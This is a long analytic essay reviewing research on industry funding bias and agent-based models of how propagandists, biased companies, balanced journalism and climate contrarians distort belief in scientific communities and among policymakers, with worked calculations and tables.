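University researchers also seem to gain from working with industry. *What, Me Worry?* (2021) reviews studies by economists and business scholars, who found that academics with industry partners published more, and in higher-ranked journals. But those with industry funding were twice as likely to refuse requests for data or materials and to delay publication. The article's main criticism is that counting papers cannot establish whether they are correct, which is what philosophers of science worry about.

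The strongest objection to the idea of a funding bias comes from *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?* (Roig-Loscertales, 2026). Cochrane's methods define a bias as a systematic error, and require an identified mechanism and evidence that it distorts results. Roig-Loscertales argues that funding meets neither condition, because choosing a placebo as the comparison is legitimate, regulators must approve the plan, and a public body running the identical trial would probably get the same answer.

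He supports this with ranibizumab, an eye drug. CATT, a publicly funded trial, applied the entry criteria of the two company trials that had won the drug's approval. Under one trial's criteria, patients' sight improved by 9.8 letters on an eye chart, compared with 7.2 in the company trial. Under the other's, it improved by 10.8 letters, compared with 11.3. The company had not exaggerated the benefit, but this is a single drug, and one that works well. The example also shows how funding can affect which questions get asked. CATT's main purpose was to compare ranibizumab, at about $1,950 an injection, with a similar drug that cost about $50, a comparison that ranibizumab's maker had little reason to fund. The two drugs worked about equally well.

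The two sides disagree partly about what "sponsorship bias" means. Reutlinger (2020) counts a study as having sponsorship bias only if its result is wrong in a way that suits the sponsor. By that definition, each of Wyeth's published trials could be free of bias while the published record as a whole was badly skewed.

*The commercialization of the biomedical sciences* argues that "industry bias" is an unhelpful idea because the same problems can occur in any research. The philosopher Miriam Solomon has proposed discounting industry results by a fixed factor. In her example, which Roig-Loscertales describes, a company trial finds that a drug makes pain relief three times as likely as a placebo does, and readers would treat this as 1.46 times. That seems far too severe, since COMFIT's preliminary figure would justify lowering it only to about 2.7. A fixed discount would also penalise honest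 trials as much as dishonest ones and give companies less reason to run good ones.

Lima and colleagues prefer to judge each trial by its comparison, its outcomes and the size of its effect. Nejstgaard and colleagues' finding that influence matters more than payment supports this approach. It works well for a reader with time to study a single trial, but less well for a doctor reading summaries or anyone who can't find out what the company left unpublished. For these readers, company funding is a reasonable prompt to look for independent studies, but not a reason to assume that the result is false.

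### From papers to beliefs

All these comparisons count papers, but a field's consensus depends on what its researchers believe, which can differ from what the papers conclude. In 1986, while the industry's reviewers were finding no harm, the Surgeon General concluded that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer. Specialists could read the underlying studies, and many knew who paid for which reviews.

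People who relied on a single review were more likely to be misled. A reader who picked one of the 106 reviews that Barnes and Bero analyzed at random had a 37% chance of reading that second-hand smoke was harmless. Without the reviews by authors with industry ties, the chance would have been 13%.

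## Models in which true results are selectively passed on

Weatherall and colleagues used their simulation to test whether a propagandist could mislead people who keep receiving genuine results for as long as the research lasts and update correctly on each one, not just someone who relies on a single review.

### The two-armed bandit

The basic model comes from *Learning from Neighbours*, by the economists Bala and Goyal (1998). It describes people who learn from one another's experience, such as farmers deciding whether to plant a new crop. Philosophers of science later replaced the farmers with scientists and the crops with rival theories or treatments. The model is a *two-armed bandit*, named after the slot machines called one-armed bandits. A gambler with two machines can find out how often each one pays only by playing it.

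In the model, option A is an established treatment that everyone knows to succeed half the time. Option B is new. It succeeds with probability 0.5 + e, where e is a small amount such as 0.05, so B is slightly better. The scientists don't know this. They know only that B's success rate is either 0.5 + e or 0.5 − e, and each starts with a random credence, between 0 and 1, that it is the higher one. The simulation then runs in rounds:

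1. Each scientist uses the treatment she currently thinks better, which is B if her credence is above 0.5 and A if it is below.
2. She tries it on n patients and counts the successes.
3. She reports the count to the scientists she has links with, and they report theirs to her.
4. Everyone revises her credence by Bayes' rule, using her own result and those she has heard.

When e is 0.05, B succeeds 55% of the time if it is the better treatment and 45% of the time if it is the worse one. By Bayes' rule, each success then multiplies a scientist's odds in favour of B by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same number, so only the difference between successes and failures matters. If an undecided scientist sees B succeed with six patients out of ten, the difference is two, and her credence that B is better rises from 0.5 to about 0.6. Results from A don't change anyone's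 mind, because everyone already knows how often A works.

A simulation ends when either all the scientists become nearly certain that B is better (Weatherall and colleagues require a credence above 0.99) or all of them come to prefer A. In the second case they stop testing B, so they get no new evidence about it and stay wrong permanently, even though every scientist has reasoned correctly from genuine data.

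Bala and Goyal made their agents less than fully rational in two respects, mainly to keep the mathematics manageable. An agent picks whatever looks best at the moment and never tries the other option just to learn about it. She also learns from her neighbours' results but draws no conclusions from their choices. Weatherall and colleagues' agents are similar, which matters once a propagandist chooses which results people hear about.

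### When fewer links help

Bala and Goyal found that scientists can do worse when they see more of one another's results. In their model, an endless line of agents who each see only the neighbour on either side all end up with the better option, given mild assumptions about their starting beliefs. If everyone can also see a small group, which Bala and Goyal called the "Royal Family", there is some chance that the whole society settles on the worse option, because a run of bad luck in that group discourages everyone at once.

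The philosopher Kevin Zollman brought the model into the study of science. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) gives an example with four medical researchers, whose credences that a new treatment is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the last two test it. Suppose the treatment really is better, but both get a discouraging result that had a 40% chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. The chance of both getting such a result is 16%. If all four share their results, their credences fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, and nobody tests the treatment again. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her credence would have been about 0.56. She would have kept testing, and might have discovered that the treatment is better.

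Zollman then simulated small communities with different patterns of links, 10,000 times each. A ring, where each scientist hears from two others, found the truth more often than a complete network, where everyone hears from everyone, but the complete network was much faster. A ring with one extra-visible member, Zollman's version of the Royal Family, fell between the two in both reliability and speed. He also tried every possible network of three to six scientists, and found that the share of possible links that existed predicted success better than any other common measure. Communities with more links were less reliable.

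Links between scientists do harm because a string of bad results reaches everyone before anyone has had time to get better ones. In Zollman's six-person communities, about four times as many scientists changed treatment after disappointing results in the complete network as in the most reliable one. When links are sparse, some scientists keep testing treatment B for longer.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) showed in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* that this finding holds in the model only when the problem is hard because there are few scientists, small studies or little difference between the options. Zollman accepts this in a recent review, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, and adds that keeping a variety of approaches alive also slows agreement. Several laboratory experiments have found that groups sometimes do better when they share less information, though those groups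 were searching among many solutions instead of choosing between two.

In Zollman's model, only bad luck can mislead the scientists, so the main drawback of a slow debate is the delay. If there is also a propagandist, a slow debate gives them time to influence the public.

### Adding policymakers and a propagandist

Weatherall and colleagues added policymakers and a propagandist. Each policymaker listens to a fixed number of scientists, updates her credence as they do, and influences nobody. The policymakers start out sceptical, with credences in B spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. The propagandist sees every scientist's results, can talk to every policymaker, and wants them all to prefer A.

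In the first version, selective sharing, the propagandist goes through the scientists' results each round and passes on only those in which B succeeded less than half the time. The policymakers update their beliefs on these results and on everything they hear from their own scientists.

Weatherall and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings, varying the number of scientists from 4 to 50, the number of patients per study from 1 to 1,000, and B's success rate from 0.51 to 0.7. Under many of these settings, the scientists became nearly certain of the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite. Without a propagandist, the policymakers lagged slightly behind the scientists but ended up with accurate beliefs.

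The propagandist in this model never communicates with the scientists, so the model cannot show whether the propagandist could mislead them too. Other models address this question by putting a biased member inside the community. Weatherall and colleagues also left out the runs in which the scientists themselves settled on A, which were at most a tenth of the total.

### A worked example

Weatherall and colleagues describe a tug of war between the scientists and the propagandist over the policymaker's belief. We can work out who wins on average without running a simulation if we count evidence as successes minus failures.

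Suppose 20 scientists each test B on ten patients a round, and B succeeds 55% of the time. An average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, a difference of +1. Each scientist a policymaker listens to therefore adds 1 a round, on average, to her count of successes minus failures.

The propagandist can use only studies with fewer than five successes. As with the 100 teams that each treated ten patients, about 26% of honest studies qualify. These average about 3.5 successes and 6.5 failures, so failures outnumber successes by about 3. The propagandist therefore lowers the policymaker's total of successes minus failures by about 0.79 a round (roughly 26% × 3) for every scientist in the field, including those the policymaker has no contact with.

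In general, if a policymaker listens to k scientists out of K, the average change in her evidence each round is

change = k × 2ne − K × L

where L is the loss per scientist. To find L, take every number of successes x below n/2, multiply n − 2x (the margin by which failures outnumber successes) by the probability of x, and add up the results:

L = sum of (n − 2x) × P(x), for all x below n/2

P(x) = n! / (x! (n − x)!) × (0.5 + e)^x × (0.5 − e)^(n − x)

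She drifts towards the truth if the change is positive and away from it if the change is negative. The appendix to Weatherall and colleagues' paper contains a similar calculation, in which the two influences multiply her credence. If only some of the scientists are testing B, both terms shrink in proportion, so the balance between them stays the same.

With 20 scientists, the propagandist cancels out as much evidence each round as about 15.8 scientists provide (20 × 0.79), so a policymaker must hear from at least 16 scientists directly to drift towards the truth. If she hears from ten, which is half the field and far more than most officials would manage, she loses a net 5.8 or so scientists' worth of evidence each round and becomes more confident in the wrong answer as the research continues.

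This calculation counts some results twice, because a policymaker hears her own scientists' poor results from them and again from the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues allowed this in their main simulations because repetition makes evidence more persuasive in practice. If she recognises repeats and counts them once, the propagandist can add only the poor results of scientists she doesn't hear, and K − k replaces K in the formula. She then needs nine scientists instead of 16. When Weatherall and colleagues reran their simulations this way, the pattern was similar but the propagandist had less influence, particularly over policymakers who listened to many scientists.

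The table gives the same calculation for studies of different sizes, again with 20 scientists and a 55% success rate.

| Patients per study | Studies favouring A | Gain per scientist heard | Loss per scientist in the field | Scientists she must hear, repeats counted twice | Repeats counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 0.5 | 0.71 | More than 20 | 12 |
| 10 | 26% | 1 | 0.79 | 16 | 9 |
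| 20 | 25% | 2 | 0.94 | 10 | 7 |
| 50 | 20% | 5 | 0.98 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 13% | 10 | 0.82 | 2 | 2 |

When each study has five patients, a policymaker who counts repeated results twice moves toward the wrong conclusion even if she listens to every scientist in the field. Listening to only two scientists is enough to prevent this when each study has 100 patients.

### What helps and hinders the propagandist

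The table suggests that study size matters a great deal, as do Weatherall and colleagues' simulations, in which the propagandist had almost no effect when studies were large enough. Larger studies favour A less often but are more convincing when they do, so the loss per scientist barely changes from the top of the table to the bottom. The gain from honest results grows in proportion to the number of patients and soon outweighs the loss.

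A community should therefore prefer a few large studies to many small ones. Suppose scientists can treat 100 patients a round in total, and a policymaker hears from all of them. She gains 10 a round however they divide the patients. The propagandist takes away about 14 if there are 20 studies of five patients, about 8 if there are ten studies of ten, and about 2 if there are two studies of 50. In the simulations, how the patients were divided made little difference to the policymakers when there was no propagandist.

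The pressure to publish encourages small studies, so Weatherall and colleagues suggest giving more credit for statistically strong studies, even when they find nothing, and funding a few big projects instead of many little ones. Alternatively, scientists could combine their small studies before publishing, so that the propagandist can't pick out individual results.

The number of scientists a policymaker must hear from also depends on the size of the effect. With 20 scientists and ten patients per study, the policymaker must hear from 16 if B succeeds 55% of the time, five if it succeeds 60% of the time, and one if it succeeds 70% of the time. Large effects produce few misleading studies to share, but Weatherall and colleagues point out that research on human health produces many.

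Adding scientists to a field can make a policymaker more likely to be misled. If she has time to follow only ten scientists, each of whom treats ten patients a round, then according to the formula she drifts towards the truth when the field has 12 members and away from it when the field has 13. The extra scientist produces misleading results for the propagandist to pass on, but she has no time to follow that scientist directly. The simulations often showed the same pattern, but not always, because the size of the field also affects how quickly scientists agree.

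That speed can help either side. If the 20 scientists start out undecided, each needs about 23 more successes than failures to reach a credence of 0.99 in B. This takes about two rounds if everyone hears everyone, and about eight on a ring, where each scientist has only her own result and her two neighbours'. For a policymaker who starts at 0.25 and listens to ten scientists, the tally of successes minus failures falls by 5.8 a round. Her credence in B is about 0.03 after two rounds and about 0.00003 after eight.

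A sparse network, which Zollman found could protect scientists from being misled by their own unlucky results, can be worse for the public. Weatherall and colleagues found this in simulations of a hard problem, with a 55% success rate and studies of five patients. On an easier problem, with a 70% success rate and studies of 20 patients, the scientists had more influence on policymakers than industry did, and the sparse ring network, where scientists learned more slowly, gave policymakers more time to learn from them.

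I would not put too much weight on the effect of speed, because it depends on measuring beliefs at the moment the scientists agree. Weatherall and colleagues note that if the scientists kept testing B and the propagandist kept sharing results, the policymakers would eventually become certain of one answer or the other, depending on which side influenced them more. The tobacco companies kept spreading doubt for decades after the Surgeon General's report of 1964, so a faster consensus might have helped the public less than the simulations suggest.

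### When the propagandist runs its own studies

In the second version of the model, called biased production, the propagandist tests B itself and releases only the studies unfavourable to B, instead of sharing other people's results. The policymakers also hear from their own scientists, as before.

Adding scientists now always helps, because the propagandist no longer passes their misleading results on to policymakers. Listening to more scientists and having a larger difference between the treatments also help. The propagandist's budget becomes the main danger. Suppose a policymaker hears from five scientists, who each treat ten patients a round with a treatment that succeeds 55% of the time. She still drifts towards the truth if the propagandist runs six studies of the same size, but away from it if the propagandist runs seven.

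The propagandist does better still by dividing its budget into the smallest possible studies. Weatherall and colleagues consider one that can afford 1,000 patients. If it puts them all in one study, that study will almost certainly favour B, and the propagandist will have nothing to release. If it runs 1,000 studies of one patient each, B will fail in about 450 of them. If it releases only those, B will appear never to work.

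| How the propagandist divides 1,000 patients | Average evidence against B that it can release |
|---|---|
| One study of 1,000 | Almost none |
| Ten studies of 100 | 8 |
| 100 studies of ten | 79 |
| 1,000 studies of one | 450 |

A thousand patients treated by honest scientists yield an average of +100. In the most extreme case, the scientists would therefore need to treat 4,500 patients, and the policymaker would need to hear about all of them, to cancel out the propagandist's 1,000.

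Weatherall and colleagues advise their hypothetical propagandist to choose the smallest study that readers will accept, because nobody would take a journal full of one-patient studies seriously. A field that accepts small studies from its own members will find it hard to dismiss a company's studies for being small.

Weatherall and colleagues conclude that selective sharing is often the better strategy, especially when the field is large and the problem is hard. In the worked example, 20 independent scientists supply the propagandist with about 15.8 a round at no cost. To match that with its own ten-patient studies, the propagandist would have to treat 200 patients a round. Industry research can also fail to produce the desired results, and readers may discount it because of who paid for it. When a company passes on an independent study, readers can check who funded it and find nothing wrong.

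In *Industry influencing collective scientific reasoning*, Schöppl (2025) simulated a similar filter on private research, but with scientists as the audience and a more elaborate model of argument. Schöppl also judged industry influence to be a plausible threat.

### Balanced journalism

People can also filter evidence for respectable reasons, without meaning to mislead anyone. From 1949 to 1987, the American broadcasting regulator's Fairness Doctrine required stations to cover controversial subjects in a balanced way, which in practice meant giving each side roughly equal time. According to Oreskes and Conway, the tobacco industry used the rule to insist that broadcasters cover research favourable to the industry.

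Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who was the policymakers' only source of information. A "fair" journalist reported one randomly chosen result favouring B and one favouring A each round, repeating an earlier result if no scientist had produced a new one for that side. They compared this journalist with one who reported two results picked at random and another who reported everything.

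Fair reporting never improved policymakers' beliefs, and in many settings it made them much less accurate. The policymakers still moved towards the truth whenever the scientists did, but much more slowly. In the worked example, with ten patients per study and a 55% success rate, studies that favour B have on average about 3.6 more successes than failures, and studies that favour A have about 3 more failures than successes. A balanced pair therefore has on average only about 0.5 more successes than failures, compared with 2 for a pair chosen at random, so the fair journalist's audience learns about a quarter as fast as one that hears two random studies. For an audience that heard all 20 scientists, the average difference would be 20 a round.

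Reassuringly, the audience eventually reaches the right answer, but this may depend on how simple the question is. A policymaker in this model chooses between only two possibilities, so any steady drift in the right direction eventually leads to the correct one. People often need to know how large something is, and then selective reporting can leave them permanently wrong.

*The Best Paper You'll Read Today* (Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall, 2023) models readers who try to learn the typical size and variability of events such as daily high temperatures in Phoenix. Journalists report some of the events, and readers update on the reports by Bayes' rule. The model also includes a "neutral" value that society regards as unremarkable, perhaps wrongly.

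Balanced reporting can mislead even when every story is true. Suppose events average 1 on some scale, with a standard deviation of 1, and society believes that 0 is normal. About 84% of events will fall above 0. If a journalist takes half her stories from above 0 and half from below, the events she reports will average about 0.4. Reporting more stories in the same proportions won't bring that average up to 1.

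Mohseni and colleagues studied fair reporting, hyperbole (exaggerating events), and extremity bias (reporting only surprising events). All three could give readers false beliefs when they would otherwise have learned the truth. Existing misconceptions made this worse, because what seems extreme or balanced depends on what people already believe. When readers also had confirmation bias, accepting evidence that fit their beliefs and rejecting evidence that didn't, fair reporting and extremity bias became very harmful and could split readers into opposing camps. Many people would think these two practices much more innocent than exaggeration, because they involve only true events.

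Weatherall and colleagues mention that lecturers deciding what to teach and scientists writing literature reviews are in the same position as journalists. Both groups have to leave out most studies and will usually rely on their own beliefs when choosing which to keep.

### How a policymaker could protect herself

Ignoring the propagandist would work perfectly in the model, since a policymaker who hears only from honest scientists, even just one, drifts towards the truth. Weatherall and colleagues doubt that this is practical, because propagandists often pose as credentialed scientists, and some of them are. They think it more realistic to gather results from as many scientists as possible, and to notice when people keep citing the same few studies although others are available. In the worked example, noticing the repeated citations reduces the number of scientists needed from 16 to nine.

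A policymaker could also allow for the filter, though the policymakers in the model never do. Suppose she knows that there are 20 studies in all and that the propagandist passes on every one in which B has fewer than five successes. She would expect to receive about ten studies if B succeeds 45% of the time, and about five if it succeeds 55% of the time. Receiving exactly five is about 15 times as likely in the second case, so the number of studies is evidence for B even though each of the five points the other way.

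To reason like this, she needs to know how many studies exist, which a propagandist would prefer to hide. She could find out from a public register that listed every study before it began. Without one, she has to guess how many are missing, and Weatherall and colleagues warn that guessing can backfire. In other work, O'Connor and Weatherall found that some apparently reasonable rules for discounting unreliable sources can permanently split a community into groups that no longer learn from each other.

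## Models with one biased member inside the community

The propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' simulations talked only to policymakers, so the scientists always worked with honest data. Holman and Bruner (2015), in *The problem of intransigently biased agents*, had already studied what happens when the biased party belongs to the community and its reports reach the researchers along with everyone else's. An *intransigently biased agent* keeps reporting results skewed towards one option, however much evidence there is against it. An ordinary researcher with a favourite theory may be slow to give it up, but enough evidence will eventually change her mind.

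### The drug DES

Their example is diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen. In 1939 the British Medical Research Council reported favourably on it for several menstrual and menopausal conditions. Nobody patented it, so any company could make it, and in 1941 twelve companies won approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it for menopausal symptoms. The American Medical Association advised against general use, citing side effects and animal studies that linked the drug to cancer. But two Harvard professors, Olive and George Smith, promoted it as a way to prevent miscarriage, and the FDA relied mainly on their research when it granted a further approval in 1948.

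Within five years, four better-designed studies had found that DES didn't work. More than 2,000 women had taken part in randomised trials by 1954, and in the largest trial those who took DES had more miscarriages. Doctors still wrote about 100,000 prescriptions a year throughout the 1960s. The FDA had no clear power to remove ineffective drugs until 1962, and did not warn against DES in pregnancy until 1971. By the end, at least 3% of American children had been exposed to the drug in the womb. Patients eventually drew public attention to the resulting cancers, deformed genitals and fertility problems.

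Holman and Bruner, who take the history mostly from Diana Dutton, trace doctors' belief that DES worked to its manufacturers, because the journals and most experts were against the drug and a doctor's own patients would on average have done worse on it. The manufacturers supplied the entry on DES in the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, a free handbook that more than half of busy doctors consulted daily in 1960. From 1947 to 1969 the entry recommended DES for threatened miscarriage without mentioning any contrary evidence. Sales representatives repeated the message, and the companies instructed them in memos to keep repeating it until the doctor was sold. Other memos show that the companies knew leading doctors had rejected the drug.

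Nothing a doctor said could change what the representative would say on his next visit, and the model is built around this fact.

### A drug company in the network

The model is a two-armed bandit like Zollman's, except that the doctors don't know either drug's success rate in advance, so each keeps a running estimate of both. Drug A works 51% of the time and drug B 50%.

One member of the network is a company that sells B. It tests only B and sends its results to every doctor. These results come from a distribution shifted upwards by an amount b, which represents the many subtle ways a manufacturer can improve its results. When b is 0.03, B works 53% of the time on average in the company's studies.

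Suppose all the doctors start with correct beliefs. They all prescribe A, so only the company is testing B. Each round, it adds another study putting B at about 53%. Eventually one doctor's estimate of B passes her estimate of A and she switches. Her own patients then supply unbiased data on B, which corrects her and everyone who hears from her. Once enough doctors have switched, the unbiased data outweighs the company's and they go back to A. The company is then the only source on B again, and the process repeats. Holman and Bruner conclude that the doctors cannot stay converged on the better drug for long.

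A little arithmetic shows how many doctors it takes to hold the company off. If a doctor hears m honest studies of B each round, and the company's study is the same size, B's average success rate in what she hears is

0.50 + 0.03 / (m + 1)

The average success rate reported for the worse drug is 53% with no honest studies, 51.5% with one, 51% with two, and 50.75% with three. Drug A's rate is 51%, so for A to look better, each doctor has to hear, on average, a little over two honest studies of the worse drug in every round for as long as the company keeps reporting.

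The result holds only if the bias is larger than the difference between the drugs. With b at 0.005, the company's studies would put B at 50.5%, still below A, and the doctors could safely ignore B. In medicine the difference between two drugs is often small, so a slight bias may be enough.

### Why more links help

Holman and Bruner ran simulations of 2,000 rounds and looked at what the doctors prescribed in the second half. In one network, six doctors formed a wheel, with one in the middle linked to everyone and five around the rim linked to their neighbours. They used the better drug 42% of the time, compared with 63% when every doctor was linked to every other. Zollman had found the opposite in a community without a biased member, where extra links meant that a run of bad luck could discourage everyone at once.

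The same arithmetic comes close to both figures. In the complete network every doctor hears every study, so two doctors testing B are enough to protect all six. The other four can use A, which gives 67%. On the wheel, a doctor on the rim hears only her own studies and those of her two neighbours and the middle doctor. The middle doctor hears more than enough studies of B and can always use A, so about two-thirds of the rim must test B for each rim doctor to hear two honest studies of it. The share of A across the network is then 44%.

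So the links let one doctor's refutation of the company help more of her colleagues, but they don't make anyone a better judge of evidence. In a sparse network, each small neighbourhood has to refute the company again for itself.

Even in the best-connected network, this defence leaves about a third of patients with the worse drug, B, because some doctors have to keep testing it to counter the company's studies. A strong enough bias defeats the defence. If b is 0.08, a doctor needs to hear seven honest studies of B for each one from the company. Six doctors can't supply that many even if they all test B, so they would all end up using B permanently. This fits the simulations, in which doctors with fixed links almost never prescribed the better drug when the bias was 0.08.

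### Learning whom to trust

Fixed links force every doctor to take the company's studies as seriously as a colleague's. Holman and Bruner therefore ran a second version in which she decides how much weight to give each source:

1. She has a bin for every member of the network, including herself and the company, and each bin starts with a random number of balls from 0 to 100. A source's weight is its share of all her balls.
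2. She counts each study in proportion to its source's weight. If a source with a weight of 0.1 reports 60 successes in 100 patients, she treats it as 6 successes in 10.
3. She compares the study with her own current estimate of that drug, using a t-test. The resulting score measures how far the study lies from her estimate, relative to the variation she would expect by chance. If her estimate is right, an honest study will score above 1.96 (in either direction) only about 5% of the time.
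4. She adds balls to the source's bin if the score is below 1.96 and removes some if it is above. The further the score is from 1.96, the more balls she adds or removes.

With a bias of 0.08, doctors who followed these steps used the better drug 80% of the time. Often every doctor ended up giving almost no weight to the company and roughly equal weight to everyone else.

The rule needs no information about who paid for a study, which helps when companies hide their role. An honest company would also keep its weight, unlike under Miriam Solomon's proposal to discount industry results by a fixed factor. Holman and Bruner note that NICE, the body that advises the British health service on treatments, once considered giving industry-funded studies less weight and decided against it. They suggest that something like their rule may be better than treating all well-designed trials alike whatever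 their source.

### Moderate bias survives

A larger bias always helps the company when links are fixed, but when doctors learn whom to trust, it helps only up to a point, after which it mainly makes the company easier to identify. Holman and Bruner found that doctors were more likely to settle on the better drug when the company's bias was extreme, and when studies were larger.

The table shows why, using study sizes from their simulations. It gives the typical t-score that a doctor would assign to a company study if she correctly believes that B works half the time. When that score is above 1.96, she usually stops trusting the company.

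| Patients per study | Bias of 0.03 | Bias of 0.08 | Bias of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 250 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| 500 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 6.7 |

A bias of 0.03 never reaches the threshold, even with 500 patients in each study. Chance variation affects honest studies too, so it is fair to compare the company with an honest colleague. With 100 patients in each study, a company with a bias of 0.03 would collect balls at nearly nine-tenths of the colleague's rate and end up with almost as much weight. As a rule of thumb, a bias will usually pass if it is smaller than 1 divided by the square root of the number of patients, which is 0.1 for studies of 100 patients and about 0.03 for studies of 1,000. The company's bias is fixed in the model, but a real company could learn roughly where the threshold lies and stay below it.

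The table also assumes that the doctor starts with an accurate estimate, and many won't. Suppose the company has already persuaded her that B works 55% of the time. Its next study finds 58%, three points from her estimate, while an honest study that finds 50% is five points away. With 500 patients per study, the company typically scores 1.3 and the honest colleague 2.2, so she will tend to keep trusting the company and start discounting the colleague who could have corrected her.

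Something like this happened in some runs of the simulations, where a minority of doctors kept listening to the company because its results matched beliefs it had helped to form. They also kept listening to their colleagues, perhaps because most of them were reporting on A, where there was nothing to disagree about. Groups almost never settled on the wrong drug. But the test works best for doctors whose beliefs are already accurate, and an early start helps the company a great deal. The makers of DES got an early start in 1947, when the handbook began recommending the drug for miscarriage.

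### What trust should depend on

The doctors in this model judge a source by whether it agrees with them. This is reasonable if they have grounds to trust their own judgement, but it can do damage even when nobody is trying to mislead. In earlier simulations by Weatherall and O'Connor, honest agents who discounted evidence from people with different beliefs split into lasting camps. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) extended these simulations to agents who considered several unrelated questions at once. The agents' beliefs on one question came to predict their beliefs on the others, and were generally less accurate than those of agents who trusted everyone. Distrust learned this way might therefore remove a biased member's influence but also divide the honest members.

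An alternative is to discount everyone's reports a little. *Misinformation and higher-order evidence* (Ball, Koliousis and colleagues, 2024) models communities of 64 agents who know what fraction of their members are unreliable but not which ones. Some of the unreliable agents reported results that pointed, on average, to the wrong answer. With no such agents, 97.8% of the simulations that reached agreement found the truth. When half the members were likely to mislead and the others trusted everyone fully, the figure fell to 39.8%. When the others gave every report only as much confidence as the known share of reliable members justified, it was 98.4%. In simulations that reached the truth, these cautious communities took an average of 808 rounds, compared with 416 for communities with no unreliable members. However, an actual community would rarely know how many of its members are unreliable.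 The difference between the options in the model was also tiny, so a misleading report was only slightly wrong.

Ball and colleagues also found that an unreliable member's position in the network matters. They simulated a network of 1,005 people, built from the emails of a European research institution, and made the ten best-connected members report misleading results. The community then took about 60% longer to reach an average credence of 0.7 in the truth, although 99% of its members were honest. They ran only ten simulations for each setting, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

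A source's record against known answers seems to be the safest basis for trust. In *From Individual Trust to Collective Knowledge*, Pozzi simulated groups that solve a series of problems and learn to consult members who have been right before. In stable groups of 100, about a quarter of the members held correct beliefs when they trusted everybody equally, and 85% did when they fully tracked accuracy. The gain was smaller when newcomers kept replacing members, since newcomers have no record.

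People can learn to handle unreliable sources to some extent. In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, participants tended to learn to ignore useless sources and to reverse the advice of sources that were reliably wrong. They also detected slanted sources, though with more limitations. In *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, participants played a two-armed bandit game in which programmed informants sometimes lied about whether a choice had been rewarded. Participants learned more from more credible informants, but in one of the two experiments they also learned from informants whose reports carried no information. People seem to cope better with a consistent liar than with a slightly slanted source, which fits the survival of moderate bias in the model.

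All these methods need some way of finding out who was right. Doctors in a community with a biased company can find out only from their own patients, and they gather no data on B while they are all prescribing A.

### A minority that resists the evidence

Climate scientists don't have that problem, because the temperature record grows every year whatever anybody believes. *Influence and seepage* (Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues, 2019) simulates 1,000 agents who learn from this record. Most are scientists, and a minority are contrarians, who reject the evidence for climate change. All of them start out thinking there is only a 1% chance that the climate is changing.

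The simulation runs from 1950 to 2017 on real temperature data. Each year, every agent works out the recent warming trend. Scientists use the last 15 years and contrarians the last three, since contrarian arguments often rely on short stretches in which warming seems to stop. Then the agents exchange trends in five rounds of communication. Each time an agent receives a trend, from the record or from someone else, it multiplies its odds in favour of climate change by

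10^(β − S)

where β is the trend in degrees a year and S is the agent's bias. S is zero for scientists and 0.015 for contrarians.

If the trend is a steady 0.02 degrees a year, roughly the recent rate, each report raises a scientist's odds by about 5% and a contrarian's by about 1%. With six reports a year for thirty years, a scientist's probability would rise from 1% to about 98%, and a contrarian's only to about 7%. The contrarian follows Bayes' rule, but subtracts most of the warming before applying it.

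The bias was essential. Agents that Lewandowsky and colleagues gave a three-year window but no bias still became convinced, because short trends go up more often than down. Without contrarians, the scientists were virtually certain by about 2000 with either of two temperature datasets.

Lewandowsky and colleagues then made 3%, 10% or 20% of the agents contrarians. They also varied how often contrarians spoke, from a share of the messages proportional to their numbers up to half of all messages. The scientists reached consensus in all nine combinations but took longer in eight of them. The exception was 3% contrarians with no extra exposure. Of the three percentages, 3% is closest to the actual share among climate scientists, and the larger ones are meant to include bloggers and think tanks. Lewandowsky and colleagues show the delay in graphs but do not state it in years.

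The effect on the public was greater. The simulation included 1,000 members of the public who never saw the temperature record and heard only the scientists' and contrarians' interpretations. When contrarians spoke in proportion to their numbers, the public eventually agreed with the scientists, even with 20% contrarians. When contrarians sent half the messages, the public was still undecided in 2017.

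Under the same steady trend, a person who heard only scientists five times a year would reach about 91% after thirty years, and one who heard both sides equally would reach about 43%. The second person is still moving towards the truth, since the average message favours warming. The model therefore better supports the claim that false balance delays public agreement by decades than the claim that it prevents agreement. The dates can't be taken literally. Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated public lags far behind Americans, who were about as likely to accept climate change twenty years before the paper appeared as when it did. The model also leaves out political views and the credibility of sources.

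### Two meanings of seepage

Lewandowsky and colleagues call the delay among scientists "seepage", a word some of them had earlier used for a different, psychological effect. *Seepage* (Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues, 2015) argued that scientists may adopt positions they would otherwise have been less likely to take, even while they recognise the contrarians' arguments as false and publicly rebut them. It suggested three causes. Stereotype threat is the worry about confirming an unflattering image of one's group, such as the alarmist scientist. In pluralistic ignorance, people wrongly think that few others share their view. The third-person effect is the belief that propaganda influences other people more than oneself.

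The case study was the "pause" in global warming after 1998. Contrarians claimed that warming had stopped, and scientists responded with more than 200 papers, some of which treated the slowdown as a challenge to mainstream theory. The statistical evidence for a pause was weak or non-existent. But scientists also had ordinary reasons to be interested in the slowdown, and the authors later described their evidence for seepage as circumstantial.

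The agents in the 2019 simulation don't worry about their image or have opinions about what others think. Contrarians delay them only by passing on trends from short periods, which the scientists treat as ordinary evidence. The simulation therefore shows that seepage could happen without any of the three psychological causes, but it doesn't test whether those causes operate. It also gives limited support to the original example, since the scientists' confidence clearly suffered during the years of the supposed pause only when at least 20% of the messages they heard came from contrarians.

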